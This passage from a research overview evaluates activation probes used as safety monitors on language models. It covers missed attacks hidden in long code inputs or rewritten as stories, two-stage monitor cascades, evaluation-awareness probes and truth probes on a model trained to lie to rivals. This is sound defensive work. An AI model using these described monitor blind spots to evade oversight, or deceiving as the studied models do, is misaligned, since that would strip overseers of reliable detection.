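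where each *e* is the error rate on one kind of prompt and each *w* is its weight. Missed attacks had a weight of 5 and false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50. False alarms on harmless questions about security, such as how a famous breach happened, had a weight of only 2. Suppose one threshold misses 10% of attacks and flags 0.5% of ordinary prompts, while another misses 5% and flags 1.5%. The first has a loss of (5 × 10 + 50 × 0.5)/55, or about 1.4%, and the second has a loss of about 1.8%. The first wins despite missing twice as many attacks.

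The weights can change which monitor looks best. In an earlier version of the work, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weight, the probe they selected missed 16.7% of short attacks and raised false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary short prompts, compared with 8.6% and 0.7% under the final weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had prompted to classify the same texts, ranked first under the final weights and eighth under the earlier ones, although its errors were identical. Under the earlier weights, a probe that missed 92% of the attacks hidden in long inputs came third. Statistics can't determine the right weights because those depend on how the monitor will be used, so the developer has to state that use first.

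### From short inputs to long ones

Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, so an attacker can hide a request in a large amount of code. Training a probe on such long inputs takes a lot of compute, and Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. They then tested the probes on prompts they built by adding whole code repositories to a request. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

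| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention within short windows, highest window (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs as well | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

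Averaging fails because it dilutes the signal. A 100-token request is 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token input. Taking the highest score over short stretches of text avoids the dilution, but a long input has many stretches, and each could trigger a false alarm. That is probably why the linear probe in the third row flags so many harmless prompts. The selected probe computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and reports the highest average. Training the ordinary attention probe on long inputs worked slightly better but took 22 times as much compute.

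The ordinary attention probe and the selected probe missed similar shares of short attacks, so a team that had tested only short prompts would have had little reason to prefer one over the other. An overall average can also hide failures on particular kinds of attack. For example, the selected probe missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

McKenzie and colleagues saw a milder version of the same effect. Their probe had an AUROC above 0.99 on new texts from the same generator as its training data, but averaged 0.916 on the six outside datasets. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from an outside dataset to the training data noticeably improved the results. With more examples, the probe did better than their best prompted language model. If a developer can get labelled examples from the real setting, it makes sense to use some for training and keep the rest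 for testing.

### When true cases are rare

Suppose a probe with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% screens 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are true cases. It flags 90 of the true cases and 9,999 of the other 999,900 exchanges. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are correct.

Now suppose a second check reads every flagged exchange and keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

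| | True cases | Harmless exchanges | Share that are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second check | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |

Nearly half of the remaining flags are now correct. Recall has dropped to 85.5%, because the second check wrongly rejects a few cases that the probe caught and cannot recover any that the probe missed.

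The 46% figure is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that the second check is no more likely to be wrong about an exchange when the probe was wrong about it. This is often false. In the Gemini study, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, flagged 0.3% of the ordinary prompts and 14.1% of the security questions. Security questions will therefore make up a disproportionate share of the probe's false alarms, and the second check is also more likely to flag them wrongly. If the second check kept 10% of the false flags rather than 1%, only about 8% of the final flags would be right. Developers should measure the second check's error rates on exchanges that the probe has flagged.

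The share of a probe's flags that are correct depends on how common true cases are. McKenzie and colleagues used balanced test sets, in which half the texts are high-stakes. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes texts and their best language-model monitor caught 55%. About 98% of the probe's flags would be correct on a balanced test set, but only about 30% would be correct if one text in 100 were high-stakes. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on how common true cases are, provided the cases are of the same kind, so they are the figures to report. Whoever uses the monitor can then work out the share of correct flags for their own traffic.

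Rare cases also make error rates hard to measure. The ordinary attention probe in the Gemini study raised no false alarms on 812 long harmless prompts. A probe with an actual false positive rate of 0.37% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none on that many prompts, and 0.37% of a million exchanges is 3,700 false alarms. Recall is even harder to measure. In the worked example, the probe misses 10 cases among the nearly 990,000 exchanges it doesn't flag, and a reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would most likely find none. Developers therefore estimate recall on attacks or lies that someone has constructed or collected, and the less these resemble the real ones, the less reliable the estimate is.

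### Dividing the work between two monitors

A second check allows the probe to use a lower threshold and catch more true cases, because a false alarm then leads to some extra computation rather than a refused request. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a false positive rate of 20% to 40% could be acceptable for a first filter. The second check must then be more accurate, because it receives more harmless exchanges. In the example, a 20% rate would send it about 200,000 of them. If it wrongly flagged 1% of those, about 2,000 false flags would remain alongside at most 95 true ones.

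Kramár and colleagues instead use two thresholds. The probe alone decides exchanges that score below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and a language model decides the rest. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. This design can catch cases that the probe would have missed, because the language model also checks some prompts that the probe would narrowly have let through.

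McKenzie and colleagues send the language model the exchanges whose probe scores are closest to the median, then average its score with the probe's. This makes sense on balanced test sets, where the probe is least certain roughly at the median. Most exchanges in real traffic are harmless, so the median one would be ordinary, and they say they would not recommend this design for deployment.

### Cheaper and stronger alternatives

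The main attraction of a probe is that it needs little computation. By McKenzie and colleagues' formulas, their attention probe needs about 16 million arithmetic operations for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. A separate language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 trillion to read the same conversation, a million times as many, and Llama 3.3 70B needs about 140 trillion. This comparison excludes the computation that produces the activations, which is fair only if the probe reads the model that is already handling the conversation.

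With that amount of compute, the probe did about as well as medium-sized language models. Its average AUROC was 0.916, compared with 0.929 for Llama 3.3 70B prompted to classify the text. The gap was wider at the low false positive rates that matter for a monitor working alone, where recall was 43% for the probe and 55% for Llama.

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI compared probes on GPT-4o with asking GPT-4o directly. To ask the model, they gave it a passage and a question, such as whether the passage contains violence, and took the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No". They ran the comparison on three datasets. The first was 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content. The second was GPT-4o's own answers to difficult factual questions,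 limited to questions it had got either right or wrong in all five attempts. The third was film reviews, which they classified as positive or negative.

Asking the model was a strong baseline that needed no training examples. With enough examples, ordinary probes did better, most clearly at detecting wrong factual answers. A hybrid that Tillman and Mossing call prompted probing needed fewer examples. They asked the model the question and trained a probe on the activation at the point where the answer would begin. But the hybrid makes the model process the passage again, which uses much of the compute that an ordinary probe saves.

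Tillman and Mossing think they probably underestimated how well asking the model works, because they put little effort into wording the prompts and did not let the model reason before it answered. They also report informally that a much smaller model trained for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods on the moderation tasks. Their comparison supports using probes when labelled examples are plentiful and computation is scarce, but it does not show that probes are the most accurate option overall.

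Other direct comparisons between probes and monitors that read text have given mixed results, according to *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of more powerful deception probes. Josh Engels, who worked on the Gemini probes, wrote in an online comment, speaking for himself, that a language model is usually the better choice for classification. He lists four situations in which a probe may be better: when cost matters, when nobody can trust what the model says (as with deception), when examples convey the target better than a prompt can, and when the model has the relevant knowledge but expresses its confidence badly.

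### What a probe adds to reading the text

Psychologists use the term incremental validity for how much a test improves a prediction beyond what other available information gives. For a probe, the other information is usually the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures this as the probe's best accuracy minus the accuracy of the strongest baseline that does not use the activations. One baseline always predicts the more common label. Another uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and short phrases and gives more weight to those that appear in few other texts.

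A probe's advantage over a text classifier can be small. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested whether probes could identify which files were locked as a language-model agent worked through a series of commands. The probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for a TF-IDF classifier, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from slightly below zero to 3.7 percentage points. A short program that replayed the commands got every answer right, so nobody would need the probe to monitor which files were locked.

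For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that TF-IDF came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's AUROC on one model and within 0.03 to 0.08 on another. In *Why2Speak*, probes beat TF-IDF by a modest margin before the model reasoned and by a large one afterwards. The later comparison gave the probes activations from after the reasoning but gave TF-IDF only the prompt. It shows that the model had computed something that TF-IDF did not detect in the prompt, but a monitor that could read the written reasoning might have done as well as the probes.

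Text baselines also need testing on new kinds of text. McKenzie and colleagues found that a classifier that only counted words reached 88.9% accuracy on their training data, because words such as "crisis" and "whiskers" predicted the label. They removed the texts that relied most heavily on such words. Their attention probe did much better than a TF-IDF classifier on the outside datasets, so it was detecting more than vocabulary there.

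Whether to run a probe alongside an existing monitor depends on which cases each one catches, not only on the difference in their accuracies. Suppose a text monitor and a probe each catch 80 of 100 true cases. The probe adds nothing if they catch the same 80, but together they catch about 96 if their misses are independent. They will also raise more false alarms together, so a fair test compares the combination with the text monitor alone at the same false positive rate.

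Tillman and Mossing trained a second classifier on both the probe's score and the model's own answer, and found that it did not substantially beat the better of the two. McKenzie and colleagues did find gains from combining a probe with a language model, even when that model alone did worse than the probe. But they found no such gain with the prompted Llama 3.3 70B, the model whose activations the probe reads. The two studies are compatible if a probe and the model it reads make many of the same mistakes, while a different model makes different ones. Llama 3.3 70B may also have been the best monitor, which would have left little room for improvement.

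Because activations are computed from the text, a capable enough reader of the text could in principle match any probe. A probe's incremental validity therefore depends on which reader it is compared with. The probe may add a lot to a classifier based on word counts, less to a small language model, and nothing to a large one that reasons before it answers.

### Getting the same verdict twice

A monitor should give the same verdict when it screens the same exchange again, but it may not, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can change the result. With rounding to two decimal places, 1.00 + 0.004 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. The order can change with the batch size (the number of exchanges a server processes at once), and the amount of rounding depends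 on the number format.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on 768 probes for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained each probe under one setting, then ran it under others, varying the batch size (4, 8 or 16) and the number format (three options).

Between runs, 0.076% of verdicts changed when the probes read the end of the prompt, compared with 2.8% when they read the twentieth token that the model had generated. Almost all of the increase came from differences in the generated text. A tiny rounding difference can change one word of the reply, and the rest of the reply then follows from the new word. At token 20, about 0.15% of verdicts changed where the generated text seemed to be the same in both runs, compared with 12.9% where it differed. With the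 most precise format, changing the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy. If 15 verdicts in 1,000 go from right to wrong and 12 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points, although 27 verdicts have changed. In Khatri's data, the share of verdicts that changed was two to nine times the change in accuracy, and AUROC barely changed. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts example by example.

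These results are reassuring for a monitor that reads prompts. To check a flag on generated text later, an auditor should save the reply and run the probe on it, because the model may give a different reply if asked again. But Khatri's tasks were easy, and the batches were small by commercial standards. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they work at low false positive rates on harder material, where more cases lie close to the threshold.

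### Why the direction need not be the model's own

Every figure in this procedure comes from comparing scores with labels, counting operations or rerunning the probe, so none depends on whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads. Suppose that activations have two entries, which are equal in every exchange the model handles. Probes with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) then give identical scores on each exchange, so they have the same recall, false positive rate and AUROC. The model's later layers might use only the first entry, or neither. Testing the flags cannot show which is true, and someone who needs only the flags does not need to find out.

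The best monitor may not rely on a single direction. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected passes each activation through a small neural network before averaging the results. They chose it because it made fewer serious errors than the baseline probes, and it would have been just as useful if Gemini did no similar computation itself.

McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". Anyone who interprets the probe's score as a measure of high stakes must explain this result. For monitoring, it is a false alarm, and the false positive rate accounts for such errors as long as they are about as common in the test data as in real traffic.

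## Testing whether a probe's score follows the concept it is named for

The most direct way to test whether a probe's score tracks a concept is to change one other attribute of a text, keep the concept fixed, and see whether the score changes. For example, deleting the word "emergency" from the question about exit doors changed the probe's score, even though the stakes stayed the same.

### Why high accuracy settles nothing

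In the table, *T* is 1 if a text has the target attribute, and *N* is 1 if it has the nuisance. The two scores in Klein's argument, *T* and *T* + 0.5*N*, both have an AUROC of 1, although only the second responds to the nuisance. A heavier weight on the nuisance causes errors, but they can be rare.

| *T* | *N* | Score *T* | Score *T* + 0.5*N* | Score *T* + 1.5*N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
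| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The score *T* + 1.5*N* wrongly ranks a text with only the nuisance (1.5) above a text with only the target (1). If 90% of positive texts and 10% of negative texts have the nuisance, this error affects only 1% of positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.99.

Training can make a probe give weight to the nuisance even when the target's own traces in the activation are enough to classify every training text. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression approaches this solution if the classes are separable and training runs long enough.

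Suppose the first entry of an activation depends only on the target and the second only on the nuisance. Two positive texts lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two negative texts at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first entry classifies all four correctly, and the nearest texts are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. If the probe weights both entries equally, all four texts are at a distance of 1.41, so training tends toward equal weights. The nuisance agrees with the label in only two of the four texts, but those two are the closest to the boundary when the probe uses only the first entry.

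### Changing the nuisance and nothing else

Klein measured how much weight real probes give to a nuisance. In one of the four settings, the target is a restaurant review's opinion of the service and the nuisance is its opinion of the food. An edit that flips only the nuisance might change "attentive waiter, superb pasta" to "attentive waiter, bland pasta". The measure of nuisance sensitivity is

CF*ₙ* = (mean change in score when an edit flips only *N*) / (mean score when *T* = 1 − mean score when *T* = 0)

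A change counts as positive if it goes towards the value of *N* that accompanied the target in training. The class gap in the denominator comes from texts in which *T* and *N* are unrelated. A sensitivity of 0 means the edits cause no net shift in the score, and a sensitivity of 1 means flipping the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the class does. For example, the score *T* + 0.5*N* has a sensitivity of 0.5.

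For each setting, Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B and 70 on Gemma-2-9B, using seven layers and several fitting methods. In the training data, 90% of positive texts and 10% of negative texts had the nuisance. The table gives the range of sensitivities among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent, within a margin of 0.01, to the best probe's. The best AUROC was at least 0.966 in every setting.

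| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Words such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Writer's use of "I" or "we" | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

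Changing the opinion of the food moved the "service" score 83% of the way to the other class for the most sensitive of the equally accurate restaurant probes. Accuracy did not help identify the better probes either, since the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity among the competitive ones ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings.

Checking that the scores respond to the target would not have helped either. When an edit flipped the opinion of the service, the scores of all the most accurate restaurant probes moved by 0.84 to 1.19 times the class gap, including probes whose scores also changed a lot with the opinion of the food.

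These figures depend on the quality of the edits. Crowd workers had written the restaurant edits for an earlier dataset, and a language model proposed the others. Two language models then judged each pair of texts without being told which one was the edit or what it was supposed to change. Klein used only the edits that both models accepted, which were 93% of the biography edits but 41% of the restaurant edits.

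Any rewording might disturb an activation slightly, so Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and change neither the target nor the nuisance. The typical shift was 0.01 to 0.06 of the class gap. That is far below most of the sensitivities in the table but close to those for negation, which were also small. The restaurant placebos are a weaker control because they changed less of the text than the crowd workers' edits did.

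### What balanced training data can repair

In ordinary product reviews, the use of "I" or "we" is almost unrelated to sentiment, appearing in 66% of negative reviews and 68% of positive ones. Negation is about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. But when Klein selected training reviews so that each of these features accompanied negative opinions equally often, the probes became at least as sensitive to the first person as to negation. The probes' reliance on the first person therefore came from the training sample rather than from its correlation with sentiment in ordinary reviews.

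When the nuisance was equally common in both classes, the net shift stayed within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and product reviews. The restaurant probes improved less, and their sensitivity on Qwen ranged from 0.02 to 0.28. Individual scores moved more than the average because shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out. A typical food edit still moved a review's score by about a quarter of the class gap.

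Part of the remaining effect arises because the service and food directions overlap. In these models, the cosine of the angle between them was between 0.65 and 0.83, where 1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles. A change in one opinion therefore also moves the activation along the other's direction. A difference-of-means probe has this overlap even when it is trained on balanced data.

Another repair is to erase the nuisance before fitting the probe. Klein estimated the average difference, within each class, between activations with and without the nuisance, and removed that component. On Qwen, this reduced the sensitivity of a logistic probe from 0.22 to 0.07 for gender, with no real loss of accuracy, and from 0.83 to 0.34 for food. Developers can also choose among finished probes by testing them on texts where the target and the nuisance disagree. All of these repairs require labels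 for the nuisance, so they can't help with one that nobody has thought of.

Some nuisances can't be tested by editing the text. Klein tried swapping the group named in online comments to see whether toxicity probes respond to mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people. The judges rejected most of the swaps because they changed what the comment claimed, as happens when "gay" is replaced in a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple. Unedited comments still showed that probes respond to these mentions. After training on correlated data, the most accurate probes tended to score harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither.

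Klein's claim is narrow because the study covers only linear probes on two fairly small models and tests one or two nuisances per target. It also concerns only what a score follows in the text, not what the model does with that information. The edits are imperfect too. Two other language models reread a sample of the accepted negation edits and judged 12% to 22% of them wrong, usually because the edit had changed the opinion or its strength.

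### Whether evaluation-awareness probes read the format

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Developers care about it because a model that behaves better when tested makes safety tests misleading. Researchers have looked for it by training probes to separate benchmark questions from users' requests, but benchmark questions also look different because they often have lettered options and a fixed layout.

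In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied a prompt's purpose (evaluation or deployment) separately from its format. The evaluation prompts were either standard benchmark questions or opening lines from a dialogue test. The deployment prompts were either real user requests or the same kind of request rewritten as a benchmark question. Devbunova trained one probe of Llama 3.1 8B on only the standard benchmark questions and real user requests, and another on all four kinds of prompt.

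| Prompts | Flagged as evaluation, trained on two kinds | Flagged as evaluation, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe trained in the usual way sorted prompts almost entirely by format. Length cannot explain this, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two training sets. Formality cannot explain it either, because the probe flagged almost none of the requests rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout.

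The results of training on all four kinds are encouraging but harder to interpret. The probe no longer depends on format, though it may now depend on subject matter instead. All the deployment prompts came from one collection of user conversations, and none of the evaluation prompts did, so a probe that recognised the collection's typical subjects would have scored just as well. The trained probe also flagged none of the 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, although people wrote those prompts for testing.

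In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked the models themselves to classify Devbunova's prompts. The best AUROC across 32 runs was 0.622, and several models that had done well on ordinary transcripts fell to chance, so format distorts models' answers as well as probes' scores. However, on a different set of 400 prompts, rewording cut one model's accuracy from 58% to 34%, while a probe's AUROC stayed at or above 0.98. Nayan and colleagues conclude that rewording disrupts the model's answer but leaves the internal representation intact.

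That conclusion may be too strong. Noël (2026) found in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* that a classifier that only counts words can separate the two classes of those 400 prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" and "write". The probe could have kept its accuracy because the rewording left enough of these differences in wording in place.

### Whether the direction depends on the wording

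Matching the training prompts can remove many nuisances at once. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a probe from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style, length and topic. In each pair, one prompt refers to a benchmark or test and the other reads like a user's request for help. The researcher still has to choose the words that indicate a test, and Noël's main experiment shows how much that choice matters.

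Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, put identical tasks into all 36 combinations, and computed a difference-of-means direction from each. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings, but most of the variance was specific to particular phrases.

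Different directions can still rank texts the same way, so Noël also compared the scores. Earlier studies had scored each model by how well its probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones, then tested whether larger models score higher. One study found that they do and another found the opposite. On four Qwen2.5 models, Noël could get either result by changing the wording. The correlation between score and model size was positive for 21 of the 36 wordings and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to 0.94.

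Correlations across four models are fragile, but when Noël split the scoring prompts in half, each wording gave much the same trend on both halves. Two other model families also showed trends in both directions.

Noël divided up the variation using generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed for measurements that depend on the tester's choices. Differences between the four models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. A much larger share came from how each model responded to each wording, so the models' ranking changed with the wording. Adding wordings therefore improves the comparison, while adding test items barely helps. Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine wordings, if models really differ as much as the published scores do.

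Noël also tested how high a meaningless direction would score. For four models with published scores, Noël kept the original study's method and prompts but randomly reassigned the answer labels within each pair of prompts. The resulting directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. The published statistic takes the best result from any layer, so even a direction unrelated to the concept has many chances to score high.

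Models may still represent being tested, but a researcher who has used only one wording has evidence only about that wording, and needs to try others before naming the direction after the concept.

### When two labels never come apart

Klein's probes had some training texts in which the target and the nuisance disagreed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines the case where there are no such texts. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite.

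Researchers often train truth probes on cases where they expect the model to be honest, which here means conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true value is always the answer the game requires. A probe trained to predict the truth therefore gets the same labels as one trained to predict the required answer, and training produces the same weights. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the required answer must add up to 1.

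Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma-2-9B model for deceiving rivals until it lied to them every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on conversations with rivals, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer the model was rewarded for giving. A new probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the truth from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low score does not mean that the model had learned to remove this information from its activations. The new probe had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of separating truth from the rewarded answer in the training labels.

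The ambiguity can remain even after a probe passes every check on honest cases. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording, a probe trained on that wording's ally conversations and a probe carried over from another wording were both 100% accurate on allies. On the same rival conversations, the first probe's AUROC for truth was 0.080 and the second's was 0.986.

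The labels do not guarantee that a probe will follow the required answer, either. In two models that had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the secret value, probes trained on allies still tracked the truth fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

Even the probe that scored 1.000 may have been reading a retained copy of the secret value, which the prompt states, rather than what the model takes to be true. When the model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities, the truth became readable only in deeper layers, which suggests that the probe was not just reading a word from the prompt. But Jayabahu could not train a model to deceive reliably in that version of the game.

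The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, and a developer who is watching for deception that nobody has caught yet may have none.

Probes for correct answers are similarly ambiguous. Models usually judge their correct answers to be correct, so a probe could follow the model's judgement of an answer instead of the answer's actual correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) has the model judge each answer, then sorts the answers into four groups by whether they are correct and whether the model judged them correct.

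If correctness and self-judgement each shift the activation by a fixed amount, comparing right answers that the model endorses with wrong answers that it rejects gives a direction that is the sum of both shifts. Including right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses makes it possible to separate the two shifts.

### Whether the score agrees with another measure

The tests so far check whether a probe's score responds to things other than the concept it is named for. The score should also agree with other measures of that concept, and for a model's internal states, one such measure is the model's own report. Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, compared probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with models' ratings of themselves from 0 to 9. Each rating is an average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model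 assigns to each, because the single most likely digit hardly varies.

The first version of the study reported correlations between 0.40 and 0.76 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using probe scores from just before the question. A later version, with eight models and 100 conversations each, is much less favourable. It finds that the ratings mostly reflect the activations after the question, and that asking the question changes those activations.

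Even there, the average correlation was 0.44 for wellbeing, 0.39 for interest, 0.12 for focus and 0.10 for impulsivity. Some of that correlation may be an artefact, because the probe then reads the same computation that produces the rating and may pick up the number the model is about to give.

The discriminant evidence for the ratings is also weak. In six of seven Llama and Gemma models, a state's rating was on average more closely associated with one of the other three states' probes than with its own. Ratings of different states tended to rise together (mean correlation 0.23), but the probe scores did not. A model's rating of how it felt was almost as closely associated with its rating of how the user felt as with its rating of how "the assistant" felt.

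Martorell attributes the weak agreement between the probes and the ratings to flaws in the ratings, because the probes for different states give distinct readings and adding a probe's direction to the activations changes the model's writing in the expected way. This is reasonable, but if the ratings are a poor measure, weak agreement with them is not much evidence for or against the probes. Martorell also accepts that the probes may detect the feeling expressed in a conversation rather than a state of the model that exists independently of the conversation.

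Measures of evaluation awareness disagree with one another, which suggests a problem with the concept. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across 37 models, including how well a probe detects test prompts and how well the model itself identifies them when asked. If all six reflected one ability, models that scored high on one measure should have scored high on the others. Only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant, and the correlation between the probe's performance and the model's own was −0.11. A probe can hardly measure "evaluation awareness" in general if the name covers several abilities that are largely uncorrelated.

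### Nuisances that nobody has named

Researchers can edit or balance only the nuisances they have thought of, and a critic can always propose another. No number of tests can therefore prove that a probe's score tracks the concept it is named for. Klein likewise treats passing such tests as necessary evidence of construct validity, not as proof of it.

But a tracking claim can be limited to what the tests covered. Suppose a restaurant probe had a sensitivity near zero, little movement on individual reviews and a full response to service edits. We could fairly say that its score follows the opinion of the service, not of the food, in reviews like those tested. The evidence would not justify calling it a probe for customer satisfaction or expecting it to work on hotel reviews.

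There are also fewer serious candidates than the objection implies. A probe usually picks up a nuisance because that nuisance accompanied the target in the training data, so the way the data were made suggests which nuisances to test for. Von Klinski and colleagues began with three attributes that tend to accompany true statements in the data used to train lie probes: following instructions, being likely for the model to say, and matching the beliefs of the character the model is playing. For each attribute, they built a test in which it no longer coincides with truth.

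One of the three tests separated truth from likelihood by showing the model a scoring rule that rewards false answers, along with examples of such answers, until a false answer became the more likely reply. All eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts with some answers that conflict with an instruction, passed all three. Because its training data dealt with obedience directly, its success on the other two tests is more informative than passing the obedience test.

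*UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers. For each candidate cue, the method selects texts that contain the cue but have the opposite label from the one it usually accompanies. If the classifier predicts the cue's usual label more often on those texts than when the cue is absent, the method then tests the cue with edited texts. The same screening would work on a probe's flags.

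Other checks control for many nuisances without naming any of them. One is to train the probe on pairs of texts that are identical except for one edit. Everything the two texts share is then balanced, including attributes nobody has considered, so the only possible confounds are those the edit introduces. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw test questions during training, requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of texts. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that it detects anything deeper, though it still might.

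The scores themselves also limit what an unnamed nuisance can do. Take a varied set of texts that all have the target, and let *σ* be the standard deviation of their scores. If a fraction *q* of the texts has some other attribute, the average score with it and the average score without it can differ by at most

*σ* / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

because a larger difference would by itself create more spread than there is. If *σ* is a tenth of the class gap, then an attribute found in half the texts can make a difference of at most a fifth of the gap, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

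The limit applies to averages, so two nuisances with opposite effects could mask each other. It is also weak for rare attributes, because one found in 1% of the texts could still have an effect as large as the whole class gap. And it cannot detect an attribute that is present in every text with the target and in no others, like the required answer in Jayabahu's conversations with allies. To rule that out, someone has to find or construct texts that have either the attribute or the target but not both.

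## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Editing a text can test whether a probe tracks a property, but testing whether the model uses what the probe reads requires intervening on the activations themselves. Suppose a model's activations at layer 20 record whether the user writes in British or American spelling, but no later layer uses that information. A probe could distinguish the two spellings perfectly, yet erasing the information from the activations would not change the model's reply.

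### Information that is present but unused

Neuroscientists who decode brain scans have often relied on an inference that Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the "decoder's dictum". The dictum is that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. Ritchie et al. define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. To say that a brain area represents something is therefore partly to claim that the brain uses information about it.

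The main argument for the dictum is that the classifiers are simple. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and a neuron does something similar. If the classifier can pick out the direction of motion this way, a neuron further along could too, so the information would already be in a format the brain can use. The same argument seems to apply to language models, because each layer also takes weighted sums of the activation it receives.

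Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Most cells in visual area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex (V1). Yet in one brain-imaging study, classifiers decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+, probably because V1 responds slightly differently to different directions. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would wrongly identify V1 as the one specialized for motion.

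Failure to decode information is also weak evidence that the information is absent. Single-cell recordings in macaques show that certain face-sensitive areas strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but classifiers could not decode identity from scans of the same areas.

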